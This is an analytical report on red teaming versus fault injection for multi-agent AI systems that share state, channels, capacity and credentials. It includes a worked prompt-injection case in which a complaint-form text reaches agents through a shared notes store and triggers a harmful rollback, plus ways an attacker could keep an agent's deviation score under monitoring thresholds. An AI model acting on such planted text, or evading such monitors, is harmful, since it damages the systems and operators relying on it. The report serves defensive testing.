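# Adversarial red teaming for multi-agent systems that share resources

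## The requirement and the terms it rests on

Adversarial red teaming is a form of security testing in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make a system do harm. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. The model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools that can, for example, run a command, query a database or restart a service. A system of several agents gives an attacker more to exploit than a single program does, because the agents send each other messages and often share files, computing capacity and passwords.

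Engineers also test such systems without simulating an attacker. In fault injection, they deliberately cause a failure, such as a slow tool or a lost message, and see how the system responds. Sayali Patil, who has worked on AI infrastructure at Cisco Systems and Splunk, proposes that companies use both methods. Her May 2026 guest article for VentureBeat, *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently — and wrongly*, sets out four phases of fault injection for risky agents and adds an adversarial red team wherever several agents work over shared resources. Red teaming takes time and skilled people, so it is worth adding only if it finds failures that fault injection misses. Requiring it specifically for agents that share resources makes sense only if sharing makes those failures more likely or more severe.

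### Orchestration

Multi-agent orchestration means running several agents on connected tasks, with software or a lead agent that assigns the work and passes it on. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes the coordinating software as a layer of several units. A planning unit breaks a goal into subtasks and puts them in order, while a policy unit attaches the rules agents must follow. An execution unit runs the tasks. A control unit decides which tasks can run in parallel, synchronizes them at checkpoints and divides resources among them. The layer also records progress and background facts, and it checks outputs before adding them to that record.

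Their example is a bank that screens loan applications. One agent extracts the applicant's data, another assesses the risk, and others review compliance and look for fraud, all using a shared record of the applicant. Their design uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how an agent reaches tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which standardises how agents delegate work to one another.

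Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default. One session acts as team lead and starts several teammates, each a separate instance of the model with its own working memory. The teammates take jobs from a shared task list and write to each other's mailboxes, which are text files on the user's computer.

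### What agents share

A shared resource is anything that more than one agent can read, change or use up. Sorting these resources into four kinds (state, channels, capacity and credentials) helps because each kind fails differently, so a tester has to look for different problems in each.

State covers files, code, databases and stored memory. The usual problem is that one agent's change destroys or contradicts another's. Anthropic warns that two agents on a team will overwrite each other's work if they edit the same file, and advises users to give each agent its own set of files. Two agents may also try to claim the same task from the task list at the same moment, so Claude Code locks the file while an agent makes its claim. State can also become outdated. Agents sometimes finish a task but fail to mark it as done, so every task that depends on it waits unnecessarily. In its guide to design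 patterns for AI agents, Microsoft advises against running agents concurrently when they cannot reliably coordinate changes to shared state.

Channels are the routes by which agents send each other messages, such as mailboxes, queues and chat threads. A message can be lost, late or false. Because an agent cannot safely trust another agent's claim of authority, Claude Code tells the receiving agent when a message came from another Claude session and not from the user. One agent cannot approve a permission request for another on the user's behalf, and an agent that has been refused an action cannot get around the refusal by passing the action to another agent. In one operating mode, an automated classifier also reviews every message before delivery.

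Capacity is whatever agents use up: processor time, rate limits, money, or connections in a pool (a fixed set of open database connections that programs borrow and return). The total can run out even if every agent stays within its own allowance. Providers bill for language models by token use, which grows in proportion to the number of teammates in a Claude Code team. Microsoft cites limited model quota as one reason not to run agents in parallel.

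Credentials are passwords, keys and other grants of permission. Using them doesn't deplete them, but they are dangerous because an agent can do everything its credentials allow, even things its job doesn't require. Claude Code teammates start in the lead's permission mode, except for one mode that they do not inherit. If the user has told the lead to skip all permission checks, every teammate skips them too. The user can change an individual teammate's mode only after it has started.

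The four kinds overlap. A Claude Code mailbox, for example, is a channel, but it is also a file and therefore state. The software checks each entry against the expected message format and discards entries that do not fit, but this check alone would not catch a false message in the correct format. Contention, where two or more agents need the same resource in ways that interfere, mostly involves state and capacity. Two agents that share a credential do not interfere with each other, which is partly why the sharing is easy to overlook.

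### Three agents on one cluster

Suppose an online shop runs its website on a single cluster, a group of machines that software manages as a unit, and has three agents maintain it. The monitoring agent reads logs and performance figures and records its findings in a notes store. The deployment agent releases new versions of the shop's software, restarts services and rolls back to an earlier version when a release goes badly. The cost-cutting agent removes machines and database connections that look idle. The agents all read and write the notes store and depend on the same connection pool. They also share one deployment credential, because that was quicker to set up than three.

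The notes store is state, and it is also a channel because the agents act on each other's notes. The cluster and the connection pool are capacity. The monitoring agent's job is only to read and report, but the credential lets it restart production.

Patil describes a similar failure in another guest article for VentureBeat. A remediation agent detected high latency (slow responses) on one service and restarted the service's cluster, which was reasonable given the information it had. It lacked the information that three other services were handling peak traffic, that the shared connection pool was already at 87% utilisation, and that a database the service relied on was rebuilding an index. The restart set off a thundering herd, in which many clients reconnect at once to a service that has barely recovered. Patil says she has watched this happen, but she names no company and gives no date,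 so her account works better as an illustration than as a documented case.

At the shop, the same thing might begin when the monitoring agent writes a note about slow checkouts. The cost-cutting agent has just reduced the size of the connection pool because it looked underused at four in the morning. The deployment agent reads the note and restarts the checkout service during the breakfast rush. No agent has exceeded its instructions, and each would probably have passed a test on its own.

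### Fault injection and chaos engineering

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults among LLM agents, explains that engineers usually should not wait for such faults to occur on their own, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous. Fault injection deliberately introduces them at a chosen interface, such as between two agents or between an agent and a tool, and the tester observes the downstream effects. Its main advantage is control, since a tester can repeat the same fault at the same point and compare the runs.

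Chaos engineering is fault injection run as an experiment. The practice goes back to Netflix, which built a tool called Chaos Monkey in 2011 to break parts of its own service before chance did. The *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short manifesto last updated in 2019, divides an experiment into four steps:

1. Define a "steady state", some measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. For the shop this might be the share of checkouts that succeed in a given minute.
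2. Predict that the steady state will continue both in a control group, which engineers leave alone, and in an experimental group.
3. Introduce an event of the kind that happens in real life, such as a crashed server or a severed network connection, into the experimental group.
4. Look for a difference between the two groups. A difference disproves the prediction and exposes a weakness.

The event can be a breakdown, a spike in traffic or a change in the number of machines. The manifesto strongly favors experiments on live production traffic, because systems behave differently in different environments, and it makes the engineer responsible for keeping the damage small. It calls the extent of the damage the blast radius. In this report, the term means everything that a fault, an attack or an agent's action can damage. The blast radius is harder to predict with agents, because an agent that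 notices a crashed server may respond with a rollback somewhere else.

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025) proposed a framework for applying chaos engineering to these systems a year before Patil's work, when this use of the method was, in the paper's words, "largely unexplored". *When Messages Go Wrong* lists several tools and test suites that have appeared since, including AgentChaos, which alters the responses that agents receive from their language model, and ReliabilityBench, which measures how tool-using agents perform when the services behind their tools fail.

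### Attacks and accidents

A red-team exercise is built around an opponent rather than an event. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt by an adversary, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes in order to assess how secure the organisation and its systems are. This definition predates AI agents but fits them well enough. In a test of agents, too, the testers have a harmful goal, and the work of the whole organisation is at risk, not just a single component. The attackers may be people or programs, and they adapt to what they find.

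An attacker chooses where and when to attack, watches the result, and then tries something else. Accidental faults have no goal. A server crashes whether or not the system can cope, and coping with one crash doesn't make the next one occur somewhere harder to handle.

An outdated note and a planted one can look identical from inside the system. Suppose the shop's notes store contains a note that last night's release is unstable and a rollback is safe. The note may be a month old and about a different release, or someone outside the company may have put it there by prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A customer types the text into a complaint form, the form's contents end up in a log, and the monitoring agent copies the text into its notes as a finding. The deployment agent then reads a note from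 an agent it trusts and has a credential that lets it act. In both cases the shop rolls back a release that worked. If the deployment agent had stopped to ask a human, the outdated note would have done no further harm, but the attacker could have reworded the complaint as a way to save money and left it for the cost-cutting agent.

Engineers can inject a false note as a fault once somebody has thought of it. The two methods therefore differ less in the kind of damage than in how the damaging event is chosen.

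### Patil's four phases

Patil opens her VentureBeat article with an agent that monitors a company's infrastructure for anomalies. One night it computes an anomaly score of 0.87, above its threshold of 0.75, and uses the rollback service, as its permissions allow. The rollback causes a four-hour outage. The "anomaly" was a scheduled batch job that the agent had never encountered. The engineers in the story had run load tests and a security review, but they had never examined how the agent would behave in conditions it wasn't designed for.

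She blames three assumptions in ordinary software testing. Testers assume that the same input gives the same output, which is only approximately true of a language model. They assume that failures stay bounded and traceable, although in a chain of agents one agent's poor output becomes the next one's input. They also trust a system to report accurately when it has finished a task. She proposes measuring behaviour directly with an intent deviation score, a weighted average from 0 to 1 of how far an agent's behaviour has moved from its baseline. Testers then inject faults in phases of growing scope. An agent whose score exceeds the threshold for one phase may not move on to the next phase or to production.

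In phase 1, single tool degradation, the tester slows or breaks one tool for one agent, away from production traffic. Patil wants to know whether the agent retries sensibly, whether it asks a human for help if the retries fail, and whether it starts making calls nobody designed it to make. At the shop, engineers would slow the rollback service and watch the deployment agent.

In **phase 2, context poisoning**, the tester corrupts or withholds the information the agent relies on, through missing fields, outdated baselines or contradictory sources. In Patil's sample log, the anomaly agent orders its rollback with 62% of the expected context available and without asking anyone. The name is misleading because security researchers generally use "poisoning" for deliberate corruption by an adversary, while Patil describes the ordinary decay of data in large companies.

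**Phase 3, multi-agent interference,** adds a second agent that works on overlapping data or shared resources. Patil worries that two agents that each behave correctly alone can do harm together when both have write access to the same data or resource. In support, she cites a February 2026 research paper about agents that misbehave without any adversarial prompting. The shop would test for this by running the cost-cutting agent and the deployment agent at the same time and observing the connection pool.

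**Phase 4 (composite failure)** combines slow tools, missing context, concurrent agents and outdated baselines. Patil considers this the closest a test can get to the disorder of real production, and wants stricter pass criteria than in the earlier phases.

The staged programme already covers shared resources before any red team is involved. However, its multi-agent interference phase does not include an agent, or a person controlling one, that is trying to cause interference.

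### The matrix of required tests

Not every agent needs every phase. Patil matches the depth of testing to the risk of the deployment, in a matrix with five rows:

| Type of deployment | Reversibility of actions | Data sensitivity | Required tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only recommends; a human approves everything | Not applicable | Any | Phases 1–2 |
| Agent automates low-stakes actions that are easy to undo | High | Low to medium | Phases 1–3 |
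| Agent automates medium-stakes actions | Medium | Medium to high | Phases 1–4 |
| Fully autonomous agent with irreversible actions | Low | Any | Phases 1–4, plus continuous testing |
| Multi-agent orchestration over shared resources | Mixed | Any | "Phase 1–4 + adversarial red team" |

Patil adds that any meaningful change to an agent's configuration, tools or scope should trigger a new run of the phases it affects, even if the agent has already passed them.

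In the first four rows, the tests get longer as an agent gains autonomy and its actions become harder to undo. The row for multi-agent orchestration is based on how the system is built rather than how much freedom the agents have, so a company's system can fit both this row and one of the others. For example, three agents might only make recommendations, each subject to human approval, and keep their drafts in a common notes store. They would need two phases based on their autonomy, but four and a red team based on their architecture, and Patil gives no rule for choosing. A group of fully autonomous agents with irreversible actions would fall under both of the last two rows, only one of which includes continuous testing. A cautious reader would combine the two requirements, though Patil does not say so.

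Her opening story raises another doubt about how well the matrix and the phases fit together. She places the rollback agent in the row for fully autonomous agents and says its owners had tested it only to the level for low-stakes, reversible actions. That level includes Phase 3, yet she also says Phase 3 would have given the agent a score of about 0.78, in her "catastrophic" band, and kept it out of production. These statements can hardly both be true. The story also concerns a single agent and an honest mistake, so it does not support the row that requires an attacker.

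### The standing of the proposal

The matrix is a practitioner's proposal, not a standard, and is best read as one engineer's considered judgement about where testing effort should go. VentureBeat's *Sayali Patil* page lists her as a guest author with more than six years at Cisco and Splunk, and her argument draws on that experience. She reports no trial comparing systems that went through the phases with systems that did not, and no count of the failures each phase caught.

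Patil also has a professional stake in the method. In her other VentureBeat article, she says she filed a patent on intent-based chaos engineering. *Why Agentic AI Demands Intent-Based Chaos Engineering* (Patil, 2026) describes the approach as protected under a US patent. It presents a way to decide how hard to stress each component. A program multiplies the component's centrality in the system by an index of its sensitivity and injects milder faults where the product is high. This is a method of fault injection, so her stake, as far as her own account shows, is in the phases and not in the red team, which has no part in that March article.

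It also does not appear in the one that followed in April. Patil (2026), in *What AI Systems Taught Us About the Limits of Chaos Engineering*, argues that engineers should first specify the outcome a system must preserve and then choose faults that threaten it. Patil's sample specification seems to have its branches reversed. It labels the system fragile when search quality stays high after the fault, and sound when quality drops far enough to trigger a repair. Patil notes that the syntax is not the important thing, which is fair for an essay, but a team adopting the method would still have to write its own pass conditions carefully.

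Companies would have to define the adversarial red team entirely by themselves. The phrase appears once in the May article, in the last cell of the matrix, and Patil does not explain it. She separately lists a "security red team" among the tests that companies already run before chaos testing, but does not say whether that exercise would satisfy the requirement or whether she has a second one in mind. She gives the four phases a description, a score and a rule for stopping, though she leaves the threshold for each phase to the reader. She provides none of these for the red team, and does not specify whom the attackers should imitate, whether they may start with control of one agent, or which shared resources they must try to reach.

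The wording also covers almost any orchestrated group of agents, since nearly all share at least a task list and a model quota. Read literally, it would require a red team for three Claude Code teammates reviewing a small change to a program. Patil presumably had something closer to the shop in mind, but even there her requirement doesn't define a successful attack. Suppose the testers get a false note into the store and the deployment agent ignores it. The shop fails the test if they count the planted note as a success because the cost-cutting agent will read it tomorrow, but passes if they count only an outage.

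## What theory says an attacker adds to random faults

Repeated test runs can miss a rare failure, which is one reason to add an attacker to Patil's four phases. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, it passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time therefore has a 37% chance of passing all 100 runs of a test.

Statisticians use the same formula to work out how high the failure rate could still be after a series of runs with no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies it to small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. The paper sets (1 − p)^n equal to α, the accepted risk of error, and solves for p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n). For 100 runs without a failure and a 5% risk of error, the limit is 2.95%.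 A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of runs and gives 3%.

In Carter and Woolson's example, doctors treat seven patients and none loses any hearing. From this, one can conclude with 90% confidence only that the treatment damages hearing in fewer than 31% of patients. They warn against calling a treatment harmless because a few people were unhurt by it.

### Why a low average does not limit an attacker

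The p in these formulas is an average over whatever conditions the test runs happened to produce. Let x stand for one set of conditions, such as the load on the database, the text of the notes and the moment at which each agent acts. Let q(x) be the share of runs that have those conditions, and f(x) the chance that the system then fails. The tester is estimating

p = Σ q(x) · f(x),

added up over all the conditions. An attacker can bring about particular conditions instead of waiting for them, so the number that matters is the highest f(x) among the conditions within the attacker's reach. Suppose one set of conditions turns up in one run out of 200 and brings the system down every time. The tester still has a 61% chance of 100 clean runs, while an attacker who can produce those conditions succeeds at the first attempt. If the tests never produce the conditions at all, perhaps because nobody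 thought of writing such a complaint to the shop, more runs of the same kind will not help.

Doctors can rely on the rule of three because nobody directs side effects at the patients they would hurt most. The rule also works for accidents in a computer system, as long as the test conditions resemble the real ones.

An attacker who has no control over the conditions can still keep trying. Suppose each complaint form has a 3% chance of misleading the shop's agents, which is about the highest rate that is still plausible after 100 runs without a failure. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits 50 forms has a 78% chance that at least one works.

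Random fault injection covers some conditions that a given attacker could never create. A customer with a complaint form, for example, cannot cut a network cable. But sharing resources lets an attacker affect more agents. If the monitoring agent copied planted text into a private notebook, the text could mislead only that agent. In the shop's common notes store, the same text also reaches an agent that can roll back releases and another that can remove machines. This is the best theoretical reason for focusing a red team on shared resources, though its strength depends on what the agents do with the shared material. An attacker gains very little, for example, from a common log that no agent acts on.

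### A race for database connections

A small example shows how different the effects of random faults and deliberate attacks can be. Suppose the shop's connection pool has ten free connections. Once an hour, the deployment agent checks how many are free, then takes eight for a maintenance job. The cost-cutting agent makes the same check once an hour, then removes eight that look idle. Each agent acts five seconds after checking.

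If one agent finishes before the other starts, the second finds only two free connections and leaves them alone. If the second agent checks during the first one's five seconds, both see ten free connections, both act, and the pool ends up six short. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order of the steps. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem.

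Now suppose each agent starts at a random moment in the hour, independently of the other. They collide if they start less than five seconds apart, so for any given start by the deployment agent, the cost-cutting agent must start within a window of about ten seconds out of 3,600. The exact chance is 1 − (1 − 5/3600)², or 0.28%. A tester who runs the two agents together 100 times will miss the fault with probability (1 − 0.0028)^100, or about 76%. A 95% chance of seeing it requires nearly 1,080 runs.

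The fault could do damage without an attacker. In production the agents go through this routine 24 times a day, so they would collide about once every 15 days. A hundred random runs are too few to rule out collisions this frequent.

An attacker who controls the timing can cause the collision at will. If the shop has told both agents to inspect the pool whenever a new note mentions the database, one planted note starts both at almost the same moment. An attacker with less control might instead slow the agents down, for example by flooding a service they depend on. If the gap between checking and acting grows from five seconds to sixty, the chance of a collision rises from 0.28% to 3.3% an hour.

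Extra conditions widen the difference between random runs and an attacker. Suppose a collision matters only when the pool is nearly full, which happens in one hour out of ten. If the two conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a random run's chance of triggering the fault falls to 0.028% and 100 runs miss it 97% of the time. An attacker can instead open hundreds of shopping sessions until the pool is nearly full, then plant the note.

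The race exists only because the agents share a pool, and engineers can remove it by making the check and the claim one indivisible operation. This prevents both the accident and the attack. A careful programmer might find the flaw by reading the code alone.

### Crashed machines and dishonest ones

Engineers often run copies of a service, called replicas, on different machines so that the service continues when some of them fail. Researchers in distributed computing have long distinguished two kinds of failure. A replica with a crash fault stops responding, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different false messages to different peers. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented an algorithm for Byzantine faults, the harder case, because they expected malicious attacks and software errors to make such faults increasingly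 common. Liskov, in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describes their method as an extension of a 1980s protocol that could survive only crashes.

In the standard setting, where messages can take any length of time to arrive, a service needs 2f + 1 replicas to survive f crashes and 3f + 1 to survive f Byzantine faults. With f = 1, that means three replicas for a crash and four for a Byzantine fault.

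Three replicas are enough to tolerate one crash because the service can treat a change as saved once two of them have stored it. If one of those two crashes, the other still has the change, so anyone who reads from both surviving replicas will get it. Each entry has a version number, so if the two replicas return different entries, the reader uses the newer one.

One dishonest replica defeats this arrangement. Suppose replicas A and B store a change while C is slow and misses it. Later A is slow, so a reader asks B and C. C honestly returns the old entry. B has the new entry but also returns the old one, so the reader cannot tell that the entry changed. The reader cannot rely on waiting for A, because a silent replica may never reply.

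With four replicas, the service waits for three of them to respond on every write and every read. Any two groups of three of the four share at least two members. At most one of those is dishonest, so every reader hears from at least one honest replica that stored the latest change. The algorithm then needs more rounds of messages to decide which answer to accept.

A team that tests the three-replica design only by crashing machines one at a time will correctly find that it tolerates those crashes, but they won't have tested how it handles a replica that sends false messages.

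#### When agents fail together

Both formulas depend on f. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that the protocols replicas use to reach agreement are correct only under a specific failure model, in which no more than a stated number of machines are faulty. Keidar and Marzullo (2001) complained that most designers of fault-tolerant algorithms adopt such a limit without justifying it. The usual justification would be that machines fail independently, so several failures at once are very unlikely.

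The assumption that agents err independently is hard to defend when they are built on the same language model. Suppose four agents vote on whether each new note is genuine, and the vote can tolerate one wrong answer. If each agent errs independently on 1% of notes, two or more err together on about 0.06% of notes. If the same 1% of notes fools all four, the vote fails on 1% of notes, about 17 times as often, and the three extra agents provide no protection. An attacker has a strong incentive to look for notes that fool all four.

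Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. A model's answers vary from run to run, and agents with different instructions may react differently to the same text. Using several different models ought to help. Engineers have tried a similar remedy with ordinary software, writing several independent versions of the same program in the hope that no single bug will affect more than a third of the replicas. But a blog review of Castro and Liskov's work, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), notes that this is difficult and not always effective, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

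Agents can also fail together because they depend on the same information. *When Messages Go Wrong* tested accidental communication faults and found that agents could recover lost evidence only if they still had an unaffected route to it. Four different models that all read the same corrupted notes store have no such route.

Replication has a further limit in a system like the shop's, because the agents are clients that read and write the notes store, not replicas of it. Course notes on the algorithm, University of Washington's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe surviving a Byzantine client as "ill-defined". A designer can only specify carefully what a faulty client can and cannot do to the system. Four honest replicas will preserve a false note from an agent with permission to write it, so the shop has to limit what each agent may write and what the others may do in response.

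### Harm that the intent deviation score misses

Producing a failure is only half of a test, since the tester also has to recognise it. In Patil's four phases that job falls to the intent deviation score. Her VentureBeat article gives the formula as a short program. For each dimension of behaviour, the program takes the difference between the observed value and the baseline, divides it by the baseline and caps the result at 1. It then multiplies by the dimension's weight and adds up the products:

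score = Σ weight × min(|observed − baseline| / |baseline|, 1).

Patil uses five dimensions for an agent that monitors infrastructure. She classifies a score below 0.15 as "Nominal", from 0.15 to 0.40 as "Degraded", from 0.40 to 0.70 as "Critical", and above 0.70 as "Catastrophic". The last column of the table applies these cut-offs to an agent that fails completely on one dimension and behaves normally on the rest.

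| Dimension | What the tester looks for | Weight | Result if only this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call deviation | Unexpected sequences of tool calls | 30% | 0.30, Degraded |
| Data access scope | Access outside authorised boundaries | 25% | 0.25, Degraded |
| Completion signal accuracy | False reports of success | 20% | 0.20, Degraded |
| Escalation fidelity | Failure to consult a human when unsure | 15% | 0.15, on the border of Degraded |
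| Decision latency | Decisions that take an abnormal time | 10% | 0.10, Nominal |

An agent that copied the shop's entire customer database but otherwise behaved as usual would score 0.25. For a Degraded score, Patil recommends alerting the engineer on call and monitoring more often. She recommends human review before the next action only for Critical scores, and an immediate halt only for Catastrophic ones. Failure on a single dimension, however severe, cannot push an agent into either of those two bands.

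The weights also fit awkwardly with the score of 0.78 that Patil gives her rollback agent. The three heaviest dimensions add up to only 0.75, so the agent must have deviated on at least four of the five. She adds that false reports of success alone would have been enough to flag it, but with these weights they could contribute at most 0.20.

Dividing by the baseline causes a different problem when the baseline is zero, as it is for an agent that normally makes no unauthorised reads. The program replaces the zero with a tiny number so that it can divide. Any unauthorised read then counts as a total deviation and adds 0.25, whether the agent read one file or ten million customer records.

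Some attacks do damage but leave the score at zero because the agent's behavior matches the baseline on all five dimensions. For example, a planted note may lead the deployment agent to roll back the shop's working release. The agent may still use its normal tools in the normal order, read only what it should, truthfully report that it finished the rollback, and take the usual time. It doesn't consult a human because nothing seems uncertain.

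An attacker who knows the formula can also stay below a cut-off. With these weights, tool calls can move 49% from their baseline and still score only 0.147 if nothing else changes. An attacker can aim for such a score, which accidental faults might produce only occasionally.

The deviation score also measures only one agent at a time. In the race for connections, the deployment agent takes eight connections it had found free, and the cost-cutting agent removes eight it had found idle. Both agents can score zero in a run that leaves the pool six connections short. The multi-agent interference phase is supposed to expose such joint harm, but Patil tells testers to watch the agents' deviation scores during that phase. Testers would also need a measure of the whole system, such as the share of checkouts that succeed.

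Teams can fix some of this within her framework by choosing weights that suit the agent, as she tells them to, and by setting strict thresholds. A threshold of 0.20 would stop the agent that copied the database, but also one whose tool calls had drifted by 70%. It would be simpler to fail any agent that makes an unauthorised access, whatever its average. That rule still would not catch the planted note, because in that case the agent accesses nothing it shouldn't.

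### Searching for the worst fault without an attacker

Testers can choose conditions too, so none of this proves that a company needs a red team. An engineer who suspects a race can pause both agents just after they check the pool and release them together. Patil's composite phase, which combines slow tools with concurrent agents, is less deliberate but also improves the odds. If the slow tools lengthen the gap to sixty seconds, 100 random runs have about a 97% chance of exposing the race.

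It is hard to know which faults to choose. According to an article in ACM Queue, failure testing relies on experts who study a system and guess where it is weak, which depends on "human genius" and does not scale. Computer scientists have developed two kinds of automatic search that replace much of this guessing, one for combinations of faults and one for timing.

#### Working backwards from success

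Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015), in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, start from a run in which the system succeeds and ask what could have prevented the success. Their tool, Molly, works as follows:

1. Run the program and record a correct outcome.
2. Trace the outcome's lineage, meaning all the data, messages and computations that led to it.
3. Find combinations of faults that would have cut every route to that outcome.
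4. Inject one of those combinations and run the program again. If the outcome fails, Molly has found a bug. If it survives, the program had another route, and Molly includes that route in the next search.

Molly stops when it finds a bug or has no combinations left to try. In the third step, it writes the routes as a logical formula and passes it to a solver. Suppose the shop can record an order either through the connection pool and the main database, or through a queue and a backup database. To lose the order, one fault must hit the pool or the main database, and another must hit the queue or the backup. Only four pairs of faults do this, so the tester can start with those instead of trying all 15 combinations of one or more faults.

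The paper presents the process as a match between a programmer and an adversary. They first agree on what counts as correct behaviour, the program's inputs and which faults the adversary may use. For instance, the adversary might be allowed to crash one machine and drop messages until a fixed time. After watching each run, the adversary picks the faults for the next one.

In the final round, the programmer submits a well-known broadcast protocol in which each machine forwards a new message to all the others before accepting it. The protocol is correct if machines can crash but messages always arrive. In this match the adversary can also drop messages, so it wins at once. The programmer used a sound component under conditions its designers had not assumed. A company makes the same mistake when it tests three agents separately and then gives them one connection pool.

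The researchers tried Molly on 14 fault-tolerant systems and found critical bugs in seven. For the other seven, they could guarantee that no combination of the agreed faults would break the stated rules in executions up to a certain length. Random fault injection cannot give this guarantee without running every combination.

Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method for Netflix in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*. They focused on the request that starts the Netflix application and loads a member's first list of videos. This request involves dozens of internal services, and trying every combination of faults would have taken roughly 2^100 experiments. The adapted search covered the possibilities in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which needed more than one fault at once.

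Molly repeats the same run under different faults, but Netflix was testing on live traffic and could not repeat anything exactly. The Netflix team therefore grouped requests that used the same set of services and treated each group as repetitions of one request. They recorded a bug only when more than 75% of the affected requests failed. AI agents vary even when the request is identical, so their testers would need some rule of this kind, but with a 75% threshold they would not record a fault that leads an agent to delete a database in one run out of ten.

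#### Searching over timing

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that controls which thread runs next. Threads are sequences of instructions that a computer works through side by side. With n threads and k steps, there are about n^k possible orders. If an adversary could make any one of them the only harmful order, no random method could find it with a probability above 1/n^k, which is too low to be useful for a real program.

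Most bugs are much easier to trigger than that. Burckhardt and colleagues define a bug's depth, d, as the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to cause it. The race for connections has depth 2 because the deployment agent must check before the cost-cutting agent acts, and the cost-cutting agent must check before the deployment agent acts. All other steps can happen in any order.

Their scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is able to proceed. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it drops the running thread to a lower priority. They prove that each run finds a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

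1 / (n · k^(d−1)).

Suppose two agents in the shop take 40 steps between them, counting each tool call as a step. Each run is then guaranteed at least a 1/(2 × 40), or 1.25%, chance of triggering the race, so about 240 runs give a 95% chance of finding it. Random timing needed nearly 1,080 runs. If the gap between checking and acting shrinks from five seconds to half a second, the guarantee stays the same, but random timing becomes about ten times less effective. The guarantee assumes that the agents attempt the same tool calls in each run. If the model chooses those calls only half the time, the probability falls by half.

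Burckhardt and colleagues used the method on ordinary software. They found every known bug in six sets of test programs, faster than earlier work had reported, as well as two unknown bugs in those programs and a new one in each of two widely used web browsers. *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) has the same aim for distributed systems, which are closer in structure to a group of agents.

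These searches can find worst cases involving crashes, lost messages and bad timing more systematically than hired attackers can. If the shop were worried only about its connection pool, a controlled scheduler would be a better purchase than a red team.

### Attacks outside the search

Burckhardt and colleagues can offer a useful guarantee because, in their words, bugs in practice "are not adversarial". The guaranteed minimum chance of triggering a failure falls quickly as its depth, the number of ordering constraints it needs, increases. With three agents and 40 steps, a failure that needs five constraints has a guaranteed minimum chance of only one in 7.7 million per run. A tester can reasonably neglect such failures because they are rare by accident, but an attacker who can start the agents in a chosen order may be able to cause one on purpose.

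The scheduler also uses only the inputs that the tester supplies. Burckhardt and colleagues call finding harmful inputs for such programs an open problem and do not address it. Prompt injection is an attack through the input. If the shop's test complaints are all about late parcels, the scheduler can try every order in which the agents might handle them without testing a complaint that reads like an instruction to roll back a release.

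Lineage-driven fault injection has a similar gap. Molly's adversary crashes machines and drops messages, but it doesn't plant false notes, which arrive intact and on time. Testers could add specific false notes to the list of permitted faults, and the search could then combine them with crashes and delays. But the number of possible misleading sentences is effectively unlimited, and an attacker needs only one that the testers left out.

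Molly's guarantee also covers only written rules. For example, orders can keep succeeding while an intruder copies customers' addresses. The shop can add a rule against that and search again, but the search will not identify other missing rules. An intruder who steals the deployment credential might also bypass the agents and issue commands from a laptop at home, which no scheduler controls.

A program could do part of this search by writing false notes, watching how the agents respond, and rewording the notes that almost work until the shop rolls back a release. Because the program pursues a harmful goal and adapts to the agents' responses, running it is already a red-team exercise. This supports the objection that testers can search for worst cases without installing a malicious agent in the shop's system. But when an attack depends on the meaning of a message, a person or program still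 has to find the wording, and the existing guarantees do not cover that search.

Red teams cannot supply the missing guarantee. A successful attack reveals a weakness that the shop can then repair, but a hundred failed attempts do not show that the chance of a successful attack is below 3%, because the attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of what real attackers will try. The next attacker may have more time or know a technique that the testers don't. If every attack fails, the testers can report how long they spent, what access they had and which attacks they tried, but they have no basis for putting a probability on the attacks they did not think of.

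## What experiments without an attacker have found

A company would have little reason to also pay for a red team if staged fault injection already exposed most of the failures that occur when agents share resources. Two kinds of experiment without an attacker are relevant here. In one, researchers deliberately break something, such as a message or a tool, and measure how the agents cope. In the other, they break nothing but give several agents the same budget, calendar or codebase and observe how the agents interfere with each other. None of these experiments follows Patil's four phases exactly, but most resemble one of them.

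### Where testers can inject a fault

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that can be added to an existing multi-agent system. Developers mark a few places in their code, such as where one agent messages another or calls a tool. The software records what happens at each place and can also cause a failure there. It can delay, shorten or drop a message, make a tool slow or unavailable, or make the tool return unusable output. It can do much the same to the language model. Runs with and without these failures produce the same kind of record, so a developer can compare them step by step.

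These faults cover channels well and capacity in part, since one of them imitates a provider's rate limit. The current list has no faults for shared memory, shared files or credentials. At the shop, engineers could use the tool to drop a message between two agents, or to make the notes store return gibberish to the deployment agent's queries. The tool has no ready-made way to put a believable but false note into the store or to give an agent a permission it shouldn't have, though developers can add new kinds of fault.

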